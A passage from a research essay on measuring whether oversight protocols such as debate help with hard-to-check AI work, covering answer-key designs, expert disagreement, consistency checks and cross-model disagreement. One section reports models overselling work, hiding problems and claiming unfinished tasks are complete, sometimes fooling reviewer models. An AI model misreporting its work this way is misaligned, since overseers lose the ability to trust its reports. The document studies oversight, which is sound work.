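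This is good evidence that when researchers use several different tests during development, gains carry over to other graded tests of the same problem. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks already measured, and they contrast these with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight. Anthropic points out that some failures may be too rare or too new for a benchmark to exist. The hidden benchmark and the audits are also graded automatically, so every result in the study comes from a problem with an automatic measure.

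### Tests and reviewers on the same code

Researchers who measure AI capabilities have compared automatic grading with expert judgment more directly. Their results show how well a model does the work, but not whether a protocol helps an overseer judge that work, so they can't provide a value for $N$.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, made a small comparison of test results and human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects and passed the project developers' own tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed its work on 15 of the tasks and found none of it ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task. The usual problems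 were missing tests and documentation, and poor formatting.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is larger and better controlled. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests attached. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes.

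Maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human-written changes, and METR reported each model's result as a percentage of that figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted scored 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, but others broke different parts of the program or did not solve the problem. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each agent had only one attempt, whereas human developers can revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the faults.

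METR kept the code the same and changed only the grader, so the gap cannot come from a difference in the tasks. It shows that passing the tests is an easier standard than satisfying a maintainer. Every task in both studies had tests, so the results do not show how agents do on tasks for which nobody could write them. METR mentions this selection effect in its 2025 post, noting that problems with many tests may be more clearly defined than ordinary ones.

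The result matters for oversight experiments that use tests as the answer key, because an overseer would be marked wrong for rejecting working but unmaintainable code and right for accepting it. Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI has pointed out. Developers write them to check one particular solution, so an equally good one may fail. Maintainers are not a perfect answer key either, since they rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted.

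### Clean tasks of every length

Much of the public discussion of AI progress relies on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, which produces the best-known estimates, acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real paid work and that agents did worse on messier ones. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* likewise describes most benchmarking as "searching under the streetlight".

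*Benchmarking real work* argues that choosing tasks that are easy to grade biases time horizons upwards. Longer software tasks tend to include more work that is hard to grade, and tasks with such work rarely get into benchmarks. Models also seem to do best when they can check their own progress, which is often possible on benchmark tasks.

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* explains that the choice of two-hour tasks for a benchmark matters a lot if fuzziness makes tasks harder, but not if difficulty depends only on the time a person needs. Suppose a model completes 70 per cent of clean two-hour tasks and 30 per cent of fuzzy ones. It would score 66 per cent on a benchmark where nine out of ten tasks are clean, but 50 per cent on a job with equal numbers of each. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be two hours on the job and longer on the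 benchmark.

There is little evidence that fuzziness has this separate effect, and *Benchmarking real work* itself calls the lower scores on manually graded tasks anecdotal. Long tasks may also test some fuzzy skills indirectly. An agent with an ambitious but clearly stated goal still has to decide what to do first and when to give up on an idea, even if a program grades the final result.

Open-ended research provides a more direct, though very small, test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days each and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' write-ups and clearly rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they drew conclusions from tiny datasets and rarely abandoned a failing approach.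 A run with another company's model on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults.

AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms while the agents were working, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. Adding caveats would not have helped the weak-to-strong agents, because caveats do not raise PGR. That may be part of why a slightly older model did so well on the graded problem. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and the reviewers had already answered the questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers.

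### Overselling on work that is hard to check

Poor work is more dangerous for an overseer if the model describes it as good. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models often exaggerate what they have done, leave out problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. He suspects that training causes this, because on such tasks a model can earn a reward for work that only looks complete.

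His account covers ability and honesty together, and it bears more directly on oversight than the benchmark results do because he often had a separate copy of the model review the work, which is a simple oversight protocol. The reviews were reasonable on fairly straightforward work. On harder projects, a misleading write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when he had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could get better reviews than runs that had achieved more.

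This is one person's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he says he uses models on unusually hard tasks. He also expects the behaviour he describes to become much less common within a year, except on tasks that are very hard to check. The monitors in the August study had an easier job than his reviewers because they read short training programs and looked for specific violations.

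People also have trouble evaluating long research projects carried out by AI agents. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. Researchers who read through the logs often formed wrong or biased impressions, and the score the agents were trying to raise often failed to reflect the purpose of the task. Nobody has measured how much more often models oversell work that is hard to check.

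## Which designs make test tasks less tidy but keep an answer key?

To test whether a protocol helps with work that is hard to check, researchers need tasks that are hard for the overseer but that somebody can still score. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues propose substituting tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily but a non-expert cannot, or research that was finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers can also score forecasts once the event has happened, reuse work that somebody has just completed, restore the awkward questions that experimenters usually discard, or rank the tasks in one set by how fuzzy they are.

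All six designs depart from the usual setup. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) is an example of that setup. The paper offers a common framework for comparing protocols, but its first experiments used only one small judge model and 100 questions, each with right and wrong answers.

### Tasks that an expert can judge and the overseer cannot

In sandwiching, experts already supply the answer key for checking non-expert overseers. The same procedure can be used with questions that lack clear criteria, such as whether a paper's control experiment rules out the obvious alternative explanation. An experienced reviewer may quickly see a flaw that an outsider wouldn't know to look for. Bowkis and colleagues would include tasks with complicated correlations between pieces of evidence, because they doubt that existing protocols can handle them.

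A knowledge gap alone does not make a task fuzzy. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, built tasks that depend on private conventions, such as dividing by 235 where most people would use 240, and put the conventions in a short file. Across 15 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 68 per cent of the time with the file and never without it. An oversight experiment could easily create ignorance by withholding such a file from the judge, but the tasks would stay crisp because a program can mark every answer exactly.

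*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to real review work. Its dataset, built for oversight experiments, contains long solutions to difficult problems, some correct and some with errors that experts identified. Overseers lose the advantage of checking short arguments, but they can still reject a solution by finding one mistake.

The fuzziest task in recent work of this kind is judging which of two research proposals is better. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing disagreements with a partner. Each rater spent two and a half hours on every five questions, which came to about 90 hours in total across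 all raters.

The researchers' first judgments made a poor answer key. One researcher's preference agreed with those of the two researchers in the other pair 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68 per cent for judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Among those, it was 83 per cent for proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and the team estimates that other researchers agree with its key 77 per cent of the time.

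Most of that improvement came from excluding comparisons. Across all confidence levels, agreement after the discussions was 49 per cent, slightly lower than before. Of 353 comparisons made after discussion, 65 carried strong confidence, and only 19 of those had a two-point gap. The study set out to measure fuzzy judgment but kept the pairs that somebody found easy to tell apart, much as Khan and colleagues kept only the questions on which readers were unanimous.

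Baig and colleagues tested models on these pairs, but did not test overseers using a protocol. Other recent benchmarks could also supply material for oversight tests. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests of the kind of argument found in philosophy and in speculation about AI's future, where practical feedback from experiments is lacking. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a benchmark of research advice and for evidence that scores on it don't simply rise with general progress from training on checkable tasks.

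### When the experts' key is weak

Expert keys are least reliable on the fuzziest questions, which are the ones this design is supposed to add. An unreliable key adds noise and also shrinks the measured benefit, so a protocol that helps equally on all questions can seem to stop working as questions get fuzzier.

Suppose that each question has two possible answers and the key is right with probability $r$. If the overseer's true accuracy is $a$ and the key's mistakes are unrelated to the overseer's, the measured accuracy is

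$$ar + (1-a)(1-r).$$

Each point of true benefit therefore adds only $2r - 1$ points to the measured benefit. A true benefit of 10 points shows up as 6 when $r = 0.8$ and as about 2.4 when $r = 0.62$.

Researchers can estimate $r$ from how often experts agree. Two independent experts who are each right with probability $r$ agree with probability $A = r^2 + (1-r)^2$, so $2r - 1 = \sqrt{2A - 1}$. The 68 per cent agreement that Baig and colleagues found would mean $r = 0.8$, and their initial 53 per cent would mean about 0.62. Dividing the measured benefit by $\sqrt{2A-1}$ gives the true benefit, but it also widens the margin of error, by a factor of about four at 53 per cent agreement.

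This correction assumes that experts err independently and that a right answer exists. If they share a misconception, they will agree often, $r$ will look high, and an overseer who correctly disagrees with them will lose points. The recorded discussions in Baig and colleagues' study suggest that better procedures could remove some of the disagreement. Misreading, confusing text, doubts about how well a proposal answered the question and ignorance of earlier work together explained 37 per cent of disagreements, and more careful reading might fix most of those. In another 23 per cent, researchers made different predictions, for instance about how widely a technique would work, and running the experiment could settle some of these. In 21 per cent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, and there may be no right answer.

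Baig and colleagues recommend asking researchers only about their narrow specialities, which should help with the differing expectations. A stronger solution is to use outcomes instead of opinions as the answer key wherever they are available.

### Research that finished after the training data ends

The result of a finished study can serve as an answer key, even if experts would have disagreed about it beforehand. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Specialists chose papers published after 31 March 2025, recorded each experiment's set-up and what it measured, wrote a question about the outcome and took the answer from the paper. They also supplied the background knowledge needed for an informed prediction. An oversight experiment could give the debaters and the judge all of this except the answer.

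With this design, the model cannot have learned the answer in training, provided the dates are right and nobody discussed the result earlier. The key also no longer depends on what experts think, so it can include cases in which most of the field was wrong. But the design only covers finished studies with a clear published result, and *SciPredict*'s specialists also left out purely theoretical work and computer simulations.

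The test also goes out of date, because a model trained a year later may have read every paper in it. Researchers then have to keep paying specialists to collect new papers or else use older models. For experiments on generalisation, Bowkis and colleagues suggest weaker models whose training data end earlier, because more research has been completed since that date, but these models are a poorer stand-in for an AI that knows more than its overseer.

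Papers also leave out most of the decisions that went into them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking logs of completed projects, including code, intermediate documents and meeting notes, and testing how well an agent continues the work from there compared with people. They also propose having non-experts work with agents on problems that have already been solved, while experimenters vary how the team divides and reviews the work.

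Some evidence suggests that models can help an overseer with such questions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a language-model system predicted the outcomes of AI research better than human experts did, and it also worked on unpublished ideas. The researchers could not rule out that it relied on spurious features, such as the way successful projects tend to be described. If it did, debate between such models could lead the judge to rely on the same features. The judge would then do well on finished research but badly on research that succeeds or fails for unfamiliar reasons.

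### Forecasts

The answer to a forecasting question cannot leak before the event, because it does not exist yet. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), a test on past papers, describes a properly forward-looking version. Researchers would make a dated record of the model's weights, prompts, inputs and forecasts before collecting the papers used to check the forecasts. They would then score the frozen forecasts by rules written in advance. Publication delays, gaps in the collection of papers and errors in judging matches would remain.

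To test oversight, people would forecast with and without a protocol, then wait for the outcomes. Nobody knows the answers in advance, so the question writers cannot pick questions because their answers are neat, a bias that is hard to avoid with finished research. They can still pick questions that will resolve neatly. The main drawback is time, since a study that has to report within a year can only ask about things that happen within that year, whereas the consequences of a bad safety decision might take much longer to appear.

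Experimenters can shorten the wait by producing the outcome themselves. In *rTaste* (2026), six frontier models each read a recent paper on language processing, proposed small experiments, and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set. A separate agent then tried to run all the experiments. Letting the models read and search on their own did not measurably improve their forecasts over those the same models made from only the paper and the registered plans. However, all the labels in the study came from models, and two of the three models that judged the experiments' soundness and value were also among those tested. If an oversight experiment used labels like these as its answer key, the overseer's assistant might make the same mistakes as the models that produced them.

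*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a whole series of research decisions by the final result. A person or model decides which experiments to run on an AI development problem, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the score is the final result on a hidden test set. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks. On average, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best expert to reach a comparable score, though the uncertainty was large.

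That is much better than the result on the research proposals, where Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the key 60 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for researchers. The two tests used different models and required quite different skills, so the contrast proves little by itself. Jaffe and Sherburn say they designed their tasks to be easy to verify with quick feedback, which may make progress look faster than it is. Using outcomes gave them a better key than opinion, but it also moved them back towards tasks where the goal is to improve a number.

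### Work graded by the person who has just done it

Engineers and researchers spend much of their day on tasks that nobody would put in a benchmark, because writing a reliable test would take longer than doing the task. One proposal for collecting these tasks relies on people who have just finished a task, because they can quickly judge another attempt at it.

1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down roughly what they want to achieve.
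2. They do the work and save the result.
3. A model expands the rough note into instructions that an agent can follow, and drafts conditions for judging the work. The engineer checks that the conditions make sense.
4. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point.
5. Another model grades the attempt using the conditions, or the engineer does, perhaps by asking whether it could have replaced their own work.

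The aim is for each grading to take no more than 5 per cent of the time the task took. For a ten-hour job that is half an hour, so twenty gradings would take as long as doing the job once. Obvious failures take less time to grade than borderline attempts.

This could become an oversight experiment if a second engineer who doesn't know the project reviewed the agent's work, with or without AI help, and the first engineer's verdict served as the answer key. The tasks would come from work that developers want to supervise, and they would not need automated tests. METR found that passing such tests is a lower bar than getting a maintainer's approval. This design mainly addresses $E - C$, the difference between experimental tasks and the checkable tasks that matter.

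Step 3 removes some of the fuzziness again. Part of the engineer's difficulty was working out what was wanted, and the expanded instructions may include what the engineer learned along the way. The engineer may also favour attempts that resemble their own, and neither the engineer nor the agent can tell on the day whether the code will fail in six months. Strategy documents and exploratory research remain hard to grade even for the person who has just produced them. The people who propose this procedure have been trying it out, but they give no results.

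### Putting the awkward questions back

The easiest design reuses discarded questions. Experimenters who build a reading test already have questions on which careful readers disagreed, along with a record of their votes. They can return these questions to the test and let the judge answer that the text does not settle the matter. They then report the benefit on ordinary questions separately from the rate of unjustified certainty on the disputed ones.

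An answer that is correct on one reasonable reading of an ambiguous question may deserve partial credit. The framework in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* scores each answer +1 or −1, but it could in principle use quality ratings, which would allow scores in between. UK AISI asks for a different kind of test set, made up of questions on which a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument.

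Restoring the natural balance of true and false cases also matters. Rahman and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false claims, as experimenters usually do, because otherwise a judge could score well by always giving the more common answer. Suppose that judges using a protocol approve 90 per cent of sound studies and reject 90 per cent of flawed ones. On a balanced test, nine out of ten rejections are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 studies are flawed, the judges reject 18 of them along with 98 sound ones, so about five out of six rejections are mistakes. Their accuracy is still 90 per cent, but the protocol would be far less useful to an overseer who has to act on the rejections.

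Canavan and colleagues built this kind of untidy data for methods without trusted labels, and the same could be done for debate with little extra work. The main remaining difference from real oversight is that the experimenter knows which questions have no answer. When reviewers disagree about a safety assessment, nobody can look up whether the question is unanswerable or one side is wrong.

### Plotting the benefit against fuzziness

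A single average over tidy and fuzzy questions could hide a benefit that shrinks as questions get fuzzier. Researchers can check for this by rating every question for fuzziness before the experiment, then plotting the protocol's benefit against the rating. If the line is flat, there is some reason to expect the benefit to hold on tasks slightly fuzzier than those tested. If it falls, the average benefit on tidy tasks is a poor guide to the benefit on the target tasks.

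Ratings of how fuzzy each question is can't be based on how judges did in the same experiment, because that would make "hard" and "fuzzy" mean the same thing. Expert disagreement is the easiest measure of fuzziness, but comparing a clear and a vague wording of each question would be cleaner.

Existing data could support a first attempt at such a design. Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 claims to represent varying levels of scientific consensus, although they also screened out claims that reliable sources could not verify. Baig and colleagues make their full set of ratings available to safety researchers, including the judgments they filtered out of the benchmark, so an experimenter could run a protocol on all of them and compare its performance on confident and hesitant judgments. The experimenter would have to correct for the less reliable answer key on the hesitant judgments, because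 otherwise a drop in performance might show only that the experts no longer agreed.

This design needs a larger sample because every point on the plot needs its own questions and judges. But it gives researchers direct evidence about one of the properties they would have to assume if they used reweighting.

### What still has no key

In all of these designs, each item's answer key comes from an expert, a result, an event or the person who did the work. The designs make more kinds of task checkable, but they still leave out the tasks that are hardest to check.

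Take protocol A again, which gained 12 points on the checkable 20 per cent of target tasks and lost 3 on the rest, for a true benefit of zero. Suppose that the new designs bring in another 15 per cent of the target tasks and the protocol adds 4 points on those. The average over everything checkable is now

$$\frac{0.20 \times 12 + 0.15 \times 4}{0.35} \approx 8.6 \text{ points.}$$

The bias has fallen from 12 points to 8.6, but the remaining 65 per cent of tasks must average about −4.6 points for the total to stay at zero, which is worse than the −3 for the original uncheckable group. The average drops if the uncheckable tasks that are easiest to make checkable are also the ones where the protocol does best. An experimenter would not see this lower average, but would see that the newly added tasks did worse than the old ones, which is a useful warning.

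### A debate experiment from start to finish

Finished research and graded fuzziness work well together, because a study's outcome is an equally good answer key whether or not experts disagreed about the question. The following experiment uses both, with invented numbers.

The researchers collect 600 studies that appeared after the debaters' training data ends. For each one, they write a summary of the plan and early results, a question about what happened next, and two opposing answers. For example, in one study a team trained a small model to admit its mistakes more often, and the question is whether at least half of the improvement remained when the team repeated the training on a model ten times larger. The correct answer is no. The researchers write the questions so that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and they remove any study whose result the debater model can recall when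 asked directly.

Five specialists who have not seen the study read each summary and say which answer they expect. At ten minutes a claim, this takes them 500 hours in total. The researchers then group the claims by whether the vote was 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 and draw 120 at random from each group, 360 in all.

The judges are people from outside the field, and they see the same summary. Half of the verdicts come after a debate between two copies of a strong model, and half after the same amount of time with the summary alone. The debaters don't know the outcome, just as they wouldn't on a target task. Each claim gets eight verdicts in each condition, for a total of 5,760. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, so that no debate could influence the next. Doing the same here would require 5,760 people, while all their human experiments together used 507. If each person instead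 judges eight claims, all on different subjects, 720 people are enough.

**The comparison.** The researchers measure debate's benefit against the summary alone, not against consultancy, which is easier to beat.

**The rule.** Before anyone judges a claim, the researchers publish the rule for deciding whether the benefit extends to fuzzier claims. Let $B_5$ be the benefit on the unanimous claims and $B_3$ the benefit on the 3–2 claims. They calculate

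$$F = B_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}B_5$$

with a 90 per cent interval. If $B_5$ is clearly above zero and the whole interval for $F$ is below zero, debate has failed to extend, because it has lost more than half its benefit. If the whole interval is above zero, the benefit has extended. Otherwise the result is undecided. One half is an arbitrary choice, but fixing it beforehand prevents the researchers from choosing it to suit the result.

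Experts can split 3–2 because a question requires difficult judgment or because the outcome was mostly luck, and no protocol helps with luck. So the researchers also ask the debater model for its own answers on the 3–2 claims. If it does no better than chance, a benefit of zero on those claims is not evidence about fuzziness, and the rule does not apply.

Suppose the model passes that check, with 61 per cent right on the 3–2 claims, and the judges score as follows.

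| Specialists' vote | Summary alone (per cent right) | After debate (per cent right) | Benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 66 | 80 | 14 |
| 4–1 | 60 | 69 | 9 |
| 3–2 | 54 | 55 | 1 |

Then $F = 1 - 7 = -6$. If the benefit typically varies by about 20 points from claim to claim, the margin of error on $F$ is roughly 5 points, so the interval runs from about −11 to −1 and debate has failed to extend. If the benefit on the 3–2 claims had been 5 points, $F$ would have been −2 and the result undecided, even with 720 judges. Adding judges would narrow the interval only up to a point, because the benefit would still vary between claims. To narrow it further, the researchers would need more studies.

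An experiment that used only the unanimous claims would have reported a benefit of 14 points. But all five specialists were wrong about some of those claims. These are the closest the experiment comes to a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, and the researchers should analyse them separately to see whether debate moves judges towards the outcome or towards the specialists' mistake. With 15 such claims, the margin of error on the benefit would be about 13 points, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

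## What can be tested when there is no answer key?

Some target tasks will have no answer key, however well researchers design their experiments. Researchers can still check overseers' or models' judgments on these tasks for signs of error, such as contradictions. But most of the evidence that these signs track accuracy comes from questions with answer keys, so relying on them for questions without answer keys reintroduces the selection problem.

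### Contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing models for contradictions. A consistency check uses a logical rule that the right answers to several questions must obey, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which.

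Researchers looked for contradictions in the output of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board cannot change who should win. But doing so changed the program's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions. In a position from a master-level game, the program recommended a move, and once that move was played, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 per cent to zero. A search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

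The same method works where people disagree about the right decision. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 defendants and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. We can see that something is wrong with those decisions without knowing who deserved bail.

Consistent answers, however, are almost no evidence of accuracy. Suppose that overseers answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and their negations, and contradict themselves on 80 pairs. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong answer. In the other 920 pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. The overseers' accuracy could therefore be anything from 4 to 96 per cent.

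If a share $v$ of the pairs contain a contradiction, accuracy lies between $v/2$ and $1 - v/2$. This range always includes 50 per cent, so counting contradictions with and without a protocol cannot by itself show that the protocol helped. Overseers who contradict themselves less after a debate may have become more accurate, or they may have become more consistently wrong.

A consistency check can still catch bad reasoning in a safety assessment. In the example of the ten papers, the reviewer lowered the estimated chance of scheming from 50 to 0.25 per cent, while accepting a 10 per cent chance that the tests could not detect scheming at all. Before the tests, the chance that the model was scheming and the tests could not detect it was $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Passing the tests can't lower that figure, so the final estimate should have been at least 5 per cent. The 0.25 per cent estimate is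 inconsistent with the reviewer's other beliefs, whether or not the model is scheming. This check only works if someone asks how likely it is that the tests can't detect scheming.

The rule also has to be sound. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand, but they acknowledge that some pairs might still describe slightly different events. This is a bigger problem for fuzzy questions, because two answers that seem to conflict may rest on different reasonable readings of the question.

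### Consistency as a substitute for accuracy

Consistency would be much more useful if consistent models also tended to be right. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using questions about future events. They measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For instance, a forecaster that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election will lose money to such a trader whoever wins.

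They compared these scores with Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. The forecasters were language models from 2024, and the questions came from forecasting websites and news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that models with fewer contradictions forecast better.

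| Consistency check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two wordings of one question get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first check correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions, but the third correlated in the wrong direction on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited range of forecasters, and they note that better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

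A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything, since one that always answers 50 per cent passes the second and third checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues then built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program corrected for, but they were not reliably more consistent on the other checks or reliably more accurate. Consistency may therefore be a reasonable sign of accuracy in models that nobody has tried to make consistent, but a poor one once a developer trains for it. A similar risk applies to methods such as ICM, which look for labels that predict one another.

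*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from four sets of finance problems. It changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored how well the answers to the different versions agreed. A score of at least 0.8 out of 1 counted as consistent.

Sixty per cent of the wrong answers were consistent, and in 78 per cent of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only consistent answers would retain 90 per cent of all answers and reduce the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent. About a third of the inconsistent answers were wrong, so inconsistency is a useful warning, but most of the errors would still pass. Requiring perfect consistency hardly helped.

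### Experts who can only rule an answer out

A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The researchers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in that field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, the researchers have ruled out one option, and they put the question in a separate set.

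Let $A$ be the model's accuracy, and let $h$ be the share of questions in the separate set on which the model chose the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it never chooses a ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options. Because the researchers picked the specialist at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, so the chance of a match is $1/(K-1)$. Therefore

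$$h = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = 1 - (K-1)h.$$

If there are four options and the model chooses the ruled-out one 10 per cent of the time, its estimated accuracy is $1 - 3 \times 0.1 = 70$ per cent. By this estimate, the model is wrong on 30 per cent of questions, and the specialists' rejections expose one in three of those errors.

Ruling out an option provides less information than a full answer, so the accuracy estimate is noisier. With four options and 70 per cent accuracy, 1,000 ruled-out options give a typical error of about 2.8 points, against 1.4 points for 1,000 ordinary labels. With $K$ options and accuracy $A$, matching the precision of ordinary labels takes $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many ruled-out options. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy.

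The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if exactly one of the listed options is right, the specialists' answers are correct, the choice of specialist is random, and the questions are a random sample of those the researchers care about. Researchers can guarantee the random choice of specialist. This matters because specialists who could choose which options to reject would probably reject the most obviously wrong ones, which the model would also avoid. If the model then chose a ruled-out option only 5 per cent of the time, the formula would put its accuracy at 85 per cent instead of 70. Specialists who decline hard questions could distort the estimate in a similar way.

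Random assignment does not correct the specialists' mistakes. If a specialist rejects the right answer and the model chooses another, the model's error goes unnoticed. This is most likely on hard-to-supervise tasks, where specialists and models may share a misconception.

The same arithmetic can measure a protocol's benefit by treating the overseer's verdicts as the model's answers. If unaided overseers choose a ruled-out option on 10 per cent of four-option questions, and those who have read a debate do so on 6 per cent, the benefit is $3 \times 4 = 12$ percentage points. Most debate experiments use two options, where the method doesn't help because ruling out one answer establishes the other.

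Yin and colleagues tested the formula on benchmarks by generating the ruled-out options from the answer keys. With 300 ruled-out options, the estimate for medical exam questions averaged 92.7 per cent over three runs, the same as with the full key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it averaged 77 per cent, against 78 with the full key, but individual runs varied a lot. These tests confirm that the arithmetic works, but they don't measure how often real specialists would be right, because no specialist took part.

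The method also needs a complete list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could be recast as such a list, as when engineers responsible for different parts of a product each confirm that a bug did not come from their part. They accept that neither kind of label is reliable when it is unclear what counts as a correct answer.

### Disagreement between models

A second model might help detect errors that the first model makes confidently. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable one model's answer is according to another. The second model reads the question and answer and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. A single-token answer gets a surprise score of 2 if its probability is 0.5, and 100 if its probability is 0.01. For longer answers, the score averages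 over the tokens. In their example, the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gives "1942" a low probability because the correct year is 1941.

Their other signal measures how uncertain the second model is about what the answer should be, regardless of what the first model wrote. They also tried having the second model answer the question itself and checking whether the two answers matched. The table gives each measure's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

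| Benchmark | Second model's surprise | Second model's uncertainty | Comparing the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Trivia, with a text to consult | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Trivia, without a text | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

These averages cover pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points. Over all pairs, the first model's uncertainty about its own answer scored 0.60 on MMLU, while the second model's surprise scored 0.73. But on trivia questions without an accompanying text, the first model's uncertainty scored 0.78 and beat both signals from the second model, so using a second model was not always worthwhile.

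Comparing answers worked best on every benchmark, especially mathematics, where it only requires checking whether two solutions end in the same number. Comparing two long safety assessments would be much harder, because they would differ in wording and emphasis even if both were sound. The surprise score has a related weakness, since a correct answer in unexpected wording can look improbable.

If two models make the same mistake, their agreement is falsely reassuring. For one pair of models that were almost equally accurate on the trivia questions that came with a text, the surprise score had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to models having similar gaps in their knowledge. They used seven small models with at most eight billion parameters, but much stronger models also share errors. Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude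 Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

The effect on an overseer can be large. Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If they err independently, they agree on 68 per cent of questions and are right on 94 per cent of those. If instead they are both wrong on 15 per cent of questions, they agree on 90 per cent and are right on only 83 per cent of those. The second pair looks better to an overseer without an answer key because it agrees more often. The overseer would use the earlier formula for experts who err independently and estimate each model's accuracy at about 95 per cent, when it is actually 80.

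### Flaws that never reach the overseer

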